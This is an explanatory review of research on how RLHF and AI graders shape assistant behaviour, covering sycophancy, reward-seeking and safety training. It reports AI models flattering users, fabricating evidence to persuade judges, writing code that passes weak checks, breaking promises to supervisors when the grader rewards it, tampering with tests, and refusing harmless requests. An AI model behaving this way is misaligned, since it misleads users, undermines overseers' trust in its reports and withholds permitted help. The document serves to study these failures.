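*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained with human feedback. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, Llama 2-Chat's accuracy fell by up to 27%. The assistants also gave more positive feedback on an argument or a poem if the user claimed to like it.

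The team then tested whether people and reward models prefer such behaviour. It gathered 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. It compared three kinds of answer: a bare correction, a correction that explains why the user is wrong, and a flattering answer that argues for the misconception. The flattering answers were unusually persuasive, because the team generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

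The reward model Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored the flattering answer above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Part of that result may reflect a preference for fuller answers. When the correction included an explanation, the flattering answer usually scored lower, but it still scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions, meaning those Claude 2 rated most likely to be true. Some of these errors may therefore come from the reward model not recognizing that the claims were false, rather than from it rewarding agreement.

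Five crowd-workers without internet access also compared the answers in each pair, one flattering and the other correcting the misconception with an explanation. They mostly preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The flattery was aimed at the user who held the mistaken belief, not at the workers. They had trouble telling which of two well-written answers was true, and more ratings from similar people would not necessarily fix that.

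Selecting from more answers did not eliminate sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues told a model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions and used Claude 2's reward model to select the best. About 75% of the selected answers were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal selector that always preferred truthful answers.

The effects on ordinary training were mixed. Choosing the best of up to 32 answers from a normal model reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy measured. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often. Sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed to it too.

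### How much raters favour agreement

To see what the reward model had learned from, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. A statistical model using only these features predicted raters' choices 71.3% of the time, about as well as Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favored truthful answers.

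Agreeing with the user is often right, but that analysis did not separate deserved from undeserved agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) separated them with an AI grader that judged first whether the user's claim was valid and then how far each answer endorsed it. The grader matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of a test set. The team applied it to three preference datasets: Anthropic's comparisons; Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers to their own prompts; and Community Alignment, in which people from five countries choose among four answers.

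The figures below are the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the percentage in which it was the less agreeable one:

| User's claim | Anthropic's comparisons | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Factual and valid | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Moral or interpersonal, contested | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
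| Moral or interpersonal, invalid | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The preference for agreement is small, and ties were the most common result in all three collections. Much of the preference occurs where the user was right. Chatbot Arena is the worrying exception, because its visitors favoured agreement most strongly on moral and interpersonal claims that deserved a challenge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that raters generally like flattery and models learn it from them.

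However, they did not train any models on these comparisons. A reward model trained to score agreement with valid claims highly could learn to reward agreement in general, including agreement with invalid claims. A small preference in the data can also become a large one in the policy.

### From a small reward gap to a large change

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia worked out when RLHF increases sycophancy. They started from the optimal policy for RLHF with a KL penalty of weight λ, which reweights the probability of each answer under the starting policy by e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward.

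Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let A be 1 for an answer that agrees with the belief and 0 for one that corrects it. Then

share agreeing after training − share agreeing before = Cov(A, e^(r/λ)) / Z.

Z is the average of e^(r/λ) over the starting policy's answers, and Cov is the covariance over the same answers. The covariance is positive if agreeing answers tend to have larger values of e^(r/λ) than corrections, and negative if they tend to have smaller ones. So training makes the model more sycophantic on this prompt exactly when the agreeing answers it already gives tend to receive higher rewards than its corrections.

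The proof starts from the average of A after training, which equals the starting policy's average of A × e^(r/λ), divided by Z. Subtracting the starting policy's average of A gives a fraction with Z as its denominator. The numerator is the average of the product A × e^(r/λ) minus the product of the two averages, which is the covariance of A and e^(r/λ). The argument does not depend on sycophancy, so the formula holds for any measurable trait of an answer, such as its length or whether it is a refusal.

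If λ is large, so that training changes the policy only slightly, the condition becomes simpler: agreement rises if agreeing answers get a higher average reward than corrections. The rise is then roughly

p × (1 − p) × (difference in average reward) / λ,

where p is the share of starting answers that agree.

Suppose that 30% of the starting policy's answers agree with a false belief and earn a reward of 1.0, while the other 70% correct it and earn 0.5. With λ = 5, the approximation gives a rise of 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 / 5, or about two percentage points. For smaller λ the exact formula is needed. It multiplies the odds of agreement, which start at 0.3/0.7 or 0.43, by e^(0.5/λ):

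| λ | Odds multiplied by | Answers that agree after training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.1 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 54% |
| 0.25 | 7.4 | 76% |

All three rows use the same reward model and differ only in the strength of the optimisation. With stronger optimisation, a fault that was occasional appears in most answers.

The result also depends on the starting policy. If only 1% of its answers agreed with the false belief, the same rewards and λ = 0.5 would raise that share to 2.7%. Training therefore adds few such answers when the model already states the facts regardless of the user's opinion.

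Strong optimisation can make agreement more common even when corrections have the higher average reward. Suppose now that every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth scores 3. Corrections then average 1 and agreeing answers 0.3. With weak optimisation (λ = 5), agreement falls from 30% to 28%. With strong optimisation (λ = 0.5), it rises to 71%, because training greatly increases the probability of the few agreeing answers that score 3. A developer who checked only average scores, or only a lightly trained version, would expect agreement to fall.

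Best-of-N sampling follows a similar rule, except that the weight depends on an answer's rank among the starting policy's answers instead of its exact reward. In the first example, every agreeing answer outscores every correction, so the sampler returns an agreeing answer whenever it draws at least one. With four draws, this happens 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), the same rate of agreement that training with λ = 0.25 produces.

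### Tracing the gap to raters

The reward gap comes from the comparisons used to train the reward model. When both answers agree with the user, or both correct the user, the rater's choice gives no direct information about whether raters prefer agreement to correction. Shapira and colleagues therefore look at mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees and the other corrects. For each mixed pair they take the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer, log(P/(1 − P)), where P is the probability of that preference, and average over all such pairs. If raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model has learned them perfectly, this average equals the difference in average reward between the two kinds of answer.

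A gap of 0.5, as in the first example, means that raters choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time. When λ is 0.25, that modest preference raises agreement from 30% to 76%.

Even if raters prefer agreement in most comparisons, the reward model can favour correction on average, because log-odds give heavy weight to near-unanimous choices. For example, raters might choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine-tenths of mixed pairs, but only 1% of the time in the rest, where it is outrageous. They would then favour agreement in 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds would be about −0.09, so the reward model would favour correction on average. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters badly, its errors can also hide or reverse a small bias. The paper proves that the reward gap must still favour agreement once the bias is large enough compared with those errors.

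Raters may prefer an answer that endorses a false belief because they find it kinder or because they share the belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared belief makes the bias worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person is especially likely to hold the belief. If so, thumbs-up ratings from users would be a riskier training signal than the choices of separate raters. Nobody has tested this directly. The large Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims fits the conjecture, since visitors there judge answers to their own prompts, but the three collections differ in too many other ways to settle it.

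Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a different source of bias, the raters' state of mind while they work. Someone who has spent weeks under strain, perhaps labelling distressing material, might start to favour answers that offer immediate and intense emotional validation, whether or not those answers endorse a false belief. In their version of the Bradley-Terry formula, the scores depend on the rater's state s:

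P(A preferred to B in state s) = σ(r(A, s) − r(B, s)).

The reward model doesn't receive s as an input, so it learns the average over all the states in the data. If rested raters choose a comforting answer 50% of the time, strained raters choose it 70% of the time, and each group supplies half the labels, the reward model learns a preference of 60%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions makes that estimate more precise but no closer to 50%. Checking whether raters agree doesn't help either if the same working conditions have shifted them all in the same direction.

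The paper has no data on whether this happens. It offers five predictions, an audit procedure and a plan for a pilot study, and draws no conclusions about how any released model was trained. Most public evidence of strain among such workers is about content moderation and safety labelling. Some of these workers may also compare chat answers, but there is much less evidence about that work.

### A penalty for agreement

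Better raters would be the most direct remedy, but Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction for developers who have to work with biased comparisons. It subtracts a penalty c from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

corrected reward = r − c × A.

The value of c is λ × log(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative, where m₁ is the average of e^(r/λ) over agreeing answers and m₀ is the average over corrections. In the first example, c is 0.5 for any λ, which gives both kinds of answer the same reward and keeps agreement at 30%. In the example with a few very high scores, c is 0.86 when λ is 0.5. When λ is 5, c is zero because training reduces agreement anyway.

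Many changes to the reward could stop agreement from rising. The paper proves that, of all policies that agree with the false belief no more often than the starting policy did, this penalty gives the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary RLHF would have produced. The penalty does not change the relative probabilities within each group of answers, so the model keeps whatever else it learned about writing good corrections. It does not make the model less sycophantic than it was at the start.

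In practice the developer needs a program that recognises agreement and a way to know that the user's belief is false. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and a neutral answer can be hard to tell from mild endorsement. Training will also exploit any systematic mistakes the detector makes. Setting a separate value of c for every prompt would be impractical, so the paper includes a version with one penalty for all prompts, which prevents a rise only on average. Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but they cite an earlier experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling by subtracting an agreement score from the reward. OpenAI similarly used sycophancy scores as a reward for GPT-5 but has not published its formula.

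### Testing the theory on open models

Shapira and colleagues tested the earlier steps of their argument on trivia and other factual questions, adding either a mistaken suggestion from the user or a challenge to a correct answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with three publicly available reward models of between 0.4 and 7 billion parameters. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. This share was similar across the three models and no lower for the larger ones.

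The team then divided the prompts by whether agreement scored higher and applied best-of-N sampling to a different language model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. This test is fairly easy to pass, because the team used the same reward model to sort the prompts and to choose the answers. An openly available PPO-trained version of the language model was also more sycophantic than the model before PPO training.

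The 30 to 40% figure is less certain than it looks. The team produced the two kinds of answer by instructing the model either to support the user or to be accurate. The supportive answers may also have been more cheerful or less hedged, and the reward models may have scored them higher for that reason. Some prompts are also odd tests of a false belief, such as one that asks the model for its favourite colour and suggests blue. The study provides no direct evidence about commercial reward models, which are often much larger.

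How sycophantic a model is in use depends on its context as well as its preference training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user immediately before a question designed to invite undeserved agreement. The profile increased such agreement in every model, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. The effect was weaker when 32,000 tokens of other conversation separated the profile from the question, and a profile of somebody else had little effect. The users were invented, so the figures don't estimate how often this happens in real chats. They do make it plausible that the change to ChatGPT's memory contributed to the GPT-4o problem in some conversations, as OpenAI suspected.

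### Wrong answers that people approve

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when raters can't tell that an answer is wrong. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on two difficult tasks and had people judge the models' answers from before and after training.

In the reading task, the model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes with the passage in front of them to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. The team sampled 250 questions for each task, hid which version of the model had produced each answer, and paid more for correct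 judgments.

The reading models trained against two reward models, one built from Chatbot Arena comparisons and the other from human judgments of arguments like these. The team had too little human data to train a reward model for programming, so they simulated one. In a pilot study, people had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward was therefore 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise. This score had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

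After training, people approved more answers, but the answers were hardly more often correct:

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Judgments that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers that people approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena comparisons | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
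| Programming, simulated rater | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that both versions got wrong, so it compares how convincing their mistakes were. In the second row, people ended up wrong more than half the time. Their errors also rose by much more than their approvals, which means they rejected more of the correct answers as well.

The trained reading model gave more consistent arguments for its wrong answers and supported them with evidence that was selective or made up but sounded relevant. The programming model wrote code that was harder to follow and that passed the simple checks people tend to run, even when it failed the full set of tests. Nobody had asked for either behaviour, but the training rewarded any output the reward model scored highly, and people also accepted much of that output.

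Carelessness does not explain the judges' extra errors. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the model was trained, and on programming they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests for the trained model. Between 71% and 90% of the judges, depending on the set-up, made more errors with the trained model. Models trained on actual correctness instead of the flawed reward became more accurate, and their mistakes fooled people much less often. The problem therefore came from the flawed reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

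Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong answers from the model's internal activity. Their detector worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared, but it did little better than guessing on their own programming model. A tool that detects faults introduced on purpose may therefore not detect those that training produces by accident.

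The models were small, the tasks were hard and the time limits were short, so these rates are weak evidence of how a current assistant handles everyday questions. The programming result also depends on a simulated rater. The experiment in the first row of the table is the closest to normal practice, because its reward model learned from the general comparisons that many developers have used. It bears directly on the win rates that developers report between versions, because a new version can win more comparisons without being right more often if people judge quickly and can't check the facts.

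### Rubrics that reward agreement

Replacing human raters with an AI grader removes their fatigue and their wish to be kind, but someone still has to write the grading criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write criteria for values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the criteria rewarded sycophancy anyway. Those for social harmony favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

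For each of 20 values, the team then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model twice with GRPO, once with criteria that emphasised the value and once with criteria that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasise a value agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained to favour the opposite. The difference was small, but it grew steadily during training and appeared for all 20 values. It was largest for supportiveness, at six percentage points.

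The team picked the 20 values because they were likely to make a grader favour sycophancy. With 20 values chosen at random, the differences went in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that training on kind-sounding criteria can make a model agree too much, but not that it usually does.

### When a model learns what the grader rewards

In all these cases, training makes some kinds of answer more common because a flawed grader scores them highly. A model might also learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader will reward and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and measures it by how much a model's behaviour changes when its information about the grader changes.

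The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied four checkpoints (copies of a model saved at successive stages of training) from a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. None of them is the o3 that OpenAI released. The run was meant to improve capabilities and left out safety training. The experiments also differed from ordinary preference training because they used an automated code grader instead of a reward model built from people's choices between chat answers.

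Watching a model please its grader proves little, because users and developers usually want the same thing as the grader. The researchers therefore created a conflict. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents such as memos, articles and training manuals. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed the two. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. The measure of reward-seeking is

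The measure is the rate of the style when the grader prefers it and users don't, minus the rate of the style when users prefer it and the grader doesn't.

The published results use log-odds instead of plain rates so that changes are still visible for styles that were already very common or very rare. A positive difference means that the model follows the grader over users. It matters that the grader and users have opposing tastes, because a model told only about the grader's taste might reasonably assume that users share it. Models made that kind of assumption in early trials of a simpler method.

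Before using the method on o3, the researchers tried it on models they had trained to please a known party. It identified the right party in most cases. The exception was the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

Across 14 coding tests, the o3 checkpoints increasingly followed the grader's preferences as training went on, even when these conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to any authority in the documents. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

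A second experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The documents stated either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
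|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it had learned from any of the documents, so the documents about finishing the task did not create the behaviour. The fall to 9% shows that this checkpoint could keep its word and did so mainly when the grader was supposed to reward that. A test that invited the model to falsify official reports gave the same pattern, with a small difference for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late checkpoint.

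Training that openly rewards cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b on coding problems so that it learned to tamper with the tests. On one coding style, the average difference in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for the cheating version. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the difference rose from 2 points to 15.

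Højmark and colleagues' evidence came from only one training run at OpenAI and mostly from short programming tasks. Fine-tuning on invented documents may also have changed the models in ways the team did not check. They suggest that a chat model trained with RLHF might be most sensitive to what earns reward in conversation, but they did not test one. If such a model existed, a new version that scored higher on honesty or lower on sycophancy might only have learned to recognise what those tests reward.

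## Written rules and AI graders for safety training

Developers have used AI graders in safety training since 2022. Anthropic used one to replace human judgments of harmfulness, and OpenAI used another to correct GPT-4's refusals. Both companies kept human comparisons for other parts of the reward.

### Why developers wanted fewer human safety labels

Developers turned to AI graders for safety training partly because AI comparisons are far cheaper than human ones. Human safety labels were also hard to keep consistent. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from OpenAI. When ranking answers to users who mentioned self-harm, some raters favoured those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help someone in another country. If the instructions don't cover such cases, raters rely on their own judgment, and the developer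 then has to relabel the data or collect more.

Safety policies can also change faster than a developer can replace the labels. If a company decides that its assistant may now discuss a topic, it still has old comparisons in which raters marked down answers that discussed it. A model that Mu's team trained on outdated safety labels refused too many harmless requests.

Even up-to-date labels could cause excessive refusals. Anthropic's 2022 assistant became evasive because its comparison data favoured evasive replies. At OpenAI, the first model that Mu's team trained on new human safety comparisons refused every harmless request in the test set. Those comparisons were only 1% of the reward model's data, and the raters had months of experience with similar work. But too few of the harmless prompts had a refusal marked as bad, so the reward model was trained on three times as many good refusals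 as bad ones. It scored needless refusals almost as high as helpful answers. The team corrected the data by adding a low-ranked refusal to every harmless prompt.

### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant at Anthropic without any human labels for harmfulness. They instead wrote 16 short principles, which they called a constitution. Many were variations on an instruction to choose the less harmful answer. The team picked the principles ad hoc for research and thought a wider group of people should develop later versions.

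Training began with example answers that the model corrected itself:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answered a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply.
2. The team picked a principle at random and asked the model to criticise its answer accordingly.
3. The model rewrote the answer in light of the criticism. The team repeated the criticism and rewriting until it had four revisions.
4. The team fine-tuned a base model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

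One prompt was the question about stealing from a grocery store that OpenAI had used to show InstructGPT's weakness. The helpful model recommended taking small items and going at busy times of day. Its first revision advised against theft and suggested food banks. In general, the first revision removed most of the harm. The criticisms were often inaccurate, and including them made little difference for large models.

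In the next stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each of 182,831 harmful prompts. The AI grader, another language model, read the conversation, both answers and one randomly chosen principle, then picked one of the answers. The team added 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, about 43% of the total, then trained one reward model on both sets and used it for reinforcement learning.

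The labels were usually probabilities instead of plain choices. If the grader gives answer A a probability of p, and d is the reward model's score for A minus its score for B, the loss is

loss = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d).

The loss is lowest where σ(d) = p, so a probability of 80% for A sets a target gap of 1.39 between the two scores, while a plain label for A would keep widening the gap. Probabilities gave much better results than plain labels. But when the grader wrote out its reasoning first, it almost always gave a probability near 0% or 100%, so for that version the team limited p to between 40% and 60%, which caps the target gap at 0.41. Without the limit, the policy learned to give more extreme answers.

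### What the raters found

Crowd-workers then chatted with the models and compared their answers. They judged the models trained with AI feedback less harmful than equally helpful models trained with human harmlessness labels. The new models were "virtually never evasive", according to Bai and colleagues, and usually explained why they objected to a request.

The comparison somewhat favored the model trained with AI feedback. In the new tests, the team told raters to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The earlier raters, whose choices had trained the model based on human labels, had no such instruction. The results therefore support AI feedback combined with a preference against evasion, but they don't show that the AI grader judged harm better than people would have with the same instructions. The models trained on human labels also became steadily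 less harmful during training, according to a separate measure based on ratings of whole conversations.

Constitutional AI training could also lead to over-optimisation. Models trained for too long scolded users or added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to their answers. One such reassurance ended a reply about whether white people are superior to other races. The team rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory and exaggerated answers, but reports only an impression that this helped. The grader could apply the new wording without new human labels.

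### Rule-based rewards at OpenAI

OpenAI took a narrower approach with GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), RLHF had left the model brittle where the instructions to raters were incomplete. During PPO, OpenAI therefore used a GPT-4 classifier to give the model an additional reward on some prompts for refusing requests known to be harmful and for not refusing requests known to be safe. OpenAI weighted this reward to override unwanted preferences in the reward model, and rewrote some of the reward model's conflicting training data.

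Mu's team later published a more detailed version of the method. It begins with a policy stating which requests the assistant should refuse and in what style. The team split the policy into short statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology", "criticises the user's request" or "provides at least part of what the user asked for". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. The team had noticed that language models judge single points like these more accurately than they apply a long policy all at once. The total reward is

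total reward = reward-model score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ,

where φᵢ is the probability the grader gives to statement i and wᵢ is its weight. The sum also includes the probabilities that the answer belongs to each of five general classes, from ideal to disallowed.

To find the weights, the team had a model write four answers of known quality to each prompt. For a request that the assistant should refuse, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed ones and an answer with the forbidden content. For each pair of unequal answers, the loss was

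loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse answer − total reward of the better answer),

which is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1. There were only about 20 weights for each kind of request, so an ordinary laptop could fit them in minutes. The only human safety labels were the researchers' own, on 518 answers that they used to improve the grader's instructions.

The team also tried setting the weights by hand, which makes the arithmetic easier to follow. It gave an ideal answer 1 point, an acceptable answer in poor style 1/3, and a disallowed answer −1. It then tested the same weights multiplied by ten. Suppose that a user asks for malware, that the grader is certain of each class, and that the reward-model scores are as follows (these are invented):

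| Answer | Reward-model score | Total with the basic weights | Total with weights ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, polite refusal | 0.5 | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| Long-winded refusal | 0.8 | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| Working malware | 3.0 | 2.0 | −7.0 |

The reward model was trained only for helpfulness, so it scores the malware above the short refusal, and the basic weights are too small to change that. With the larger weights, the refusal scores much higher. In the team's experiments, the model trained with the basic weights refused in the ideal style only 2.9% of the time. The larger weights raised this to 67.5%, and fitted weights to 76.7%.

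### Rules compared with human safety data

The main experiment compared three models of roughly GPT-4's size. All three learned from human comparisons for helpfulness. One had nothing else, one added the repaired human safety comparisons, and one added the rule-based reward. The first two columns give the verdicts of researchers who did not know which model had written an answer. The last is an automatic test on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT:

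| Safety training | Unsafe answers | False refusals | Unsafe answers on WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 1.9% | 30.7% |
| Human comparisons | 0% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Rule-based reward | 2.7% | 3.0% | 4.0% |

The model trained with the rules avoided most of the false refusals, but the model trained on human comparisons was safer. Mu and colleagues combine the two rates into an F1 score, which was 97.1 for the model trained with the rules and 91.7 for the other. The score weights both kinds of error equally, but a developer might reasonably consider an unsafe answer much worse than a needless refusal.

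The 2.7% is also less reassuring than it looks. Only 70 of the requests the researchers judged were ones the model should have refused; the other 283 were harmless. The margins of error imply that the rate covers about 330 answers, of which nine were unsafe. If all nine were answers to requests the model should have refused, it failed on roughly one in eight of those.

Results for a smaller model are stronger evidence for the rules. With the larger hand-set weights, 1.4% of its answers were unsafe and it refused 12.3% of harmless requests. With human safety data, the figures were 0.7% and 24.7%. The rules came close to the same safety with half the false refusals. However, the same kind of grader supplied both the reward and these automatic scores, so any mistakes it made in training could recur in the test.

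Combining human and AI feedback also helped. When the team added the rules to the reward model trained on human safety comparisons, false refusals fell by 16 percentage points. Adding them to the reward model with outdated labels cut false refusals by 10 points and made the model safer.

### Safe completions in GPT-5

Rules about when to refuse still require the developer to decide which requests the assistant should answer. This is difficult for dual-use requests, which can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) used two differently worded prompts to ask OpenAI's o3 for the same technical details about igniting pyrotechnics. The model gave full instructions when the request read like an engineering problem but refused when the wording sounded slightly more suspicious, although the information would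 have been equally dangerous in both cases.

For GPT-5, OpenAI trained the model to judge what its answer would help a user do. Under the new policy on crime, the test is whether an answer would make harm materially easier to carry out. For example, the assistant may describe in general terms how car thieves operate, but may not give a working procedure. It should still refuse if a user openly states an intention to hurt someone.

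Training started with supervised fine-tuning. The team showed a reasoning model a prompt together with the relevant written policy, recorded its reasoning and answer, and used an AI judge to remove unsafe examples. The team then trained on the remaining examples with the policy removed from the prompts, much as Anthropic had done with context distillation. The examples covered full answers, partial answers that stay general, and refusals that give a reason and suggest alternatives.

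In reinforcement learning, two reward models scored each answer from 0 to 1, one for helpfulness (h) and one for safety (s). The reward was their product:

r = h × s.

An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering safe alternatives and a clear explanation. With invented scores, four replies to a question about car theft might compare like this:

| Answer | Helpfulness h | Safety s | Reward |
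|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step guide to stealing a particular car | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Overview with one borderline detail | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Overview of common methods and how to prevent them | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |

Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores makes the reward 0 whenever the safety score is 0, whereas if they were added, a high enough helpfulness score could make up for a dangerous answer, as in the malware example. Multiplying also discourages false refusals. Any sensible answer to a harmless question has a safety score of 1, so its reward equals its helpfulness score, and a bare refusal gets almost no reward. Meta's rule for Llama 2-Chat did not discourage false refusals in this way when a prompt had the safety tag.

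### How safe completions compared with refusals

OpenAI trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, one with refusals and one with safe completions. It also compared o3, which had refusal training, with GPT-5 Thinking. Outside reviewers judged the answers to 2,000 ChatGPT prompts related to crime, with three to five reviewers for each pair. They did not see OpenAI's policy and used their own idea of what was safe:

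| Comparison | Judged safe: refusal training | Judged safe: safe completions | More helpful: refusal training | More helpful: safe completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

The controlled pair provides stronger evidence than the comparison between o3 and GPT-5, which differ in many other ways. It shows that the new safety training made the model more helpful without making it less safe, according to reviewers. But the effect of the reward formula can't be separated from that of the example answers, because both changed.

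AI graders reached similar conclusions on about 9,000 prompts. In the controlled pair, safe completions improved safety on dual-use requests and left it about the same on harmless and malicious ones, though it fell slightly on malicious requests about crime. Helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Some of that gain comes from the scale, on which a bare refusal gets the lowest score and a refusal with safety advice gets a higher one.

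GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were also less harmful than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Yuan and colleagues do not say in the main text whether people or AI graders supplied the labels for the two reward models. Other developers have taken a similar approach, and *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research that trains models to explain their refusals and suggest safer alternatives.

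### Claude's constitution in 2026

Anthropic's constitution has grown from the 16 principles of 2022 into a detailed account of how the company wants Claude to behave. The 21 January 2026 version, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), lists several Claude models among its authors. In it, Anthropic says that the document "plays a crucial role in our training process" and directly shapes Claude's behaviour.

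The statement confirms that the constitution is training material as well as a public declaration. It does not specify how much weight the constitution has relative to human comparisons, or how much it affects Claude's behaviour. The 2022 experiment did compare models trained with and without human harmlessness labels. Because the text is public, outsiders can check whether Claude behaves as Anthropic intends, but a match would not prove that the constitution caused the behaviour.

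### What developers disclose about human feedback now

Published descriptions of recent models confirm that people still contribute to training, but they give little idea of how much.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI teaches the model its Model Spec through many varied examples of the principles in practice, and penalises cheating and unauthorised actions during training. OpenAI does not specify there how much of the grading people do.

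OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form prepared under the EU's AI Act, gives more detail about the data. It lists conversations from ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, subject to users' privacy settings. It also lists synthetic data from several models, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and material made by outside suppliers and experienced professionals. Human preference labels have no separate entry and could fall under more than one of these headings, and OpenAI does not disclose their share.

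Anthropic describes the training data for Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) as a proprietary mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. In a review of the release, *Behold Mythos!* lists the training data and methods as undisclosed. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 lists a section on crowd workers in its contents, which suggests that paid raters or writers still had some part in the work. These sources don't show how much of the feedback used for these models, or for the later Fable 5.2, came from humans.

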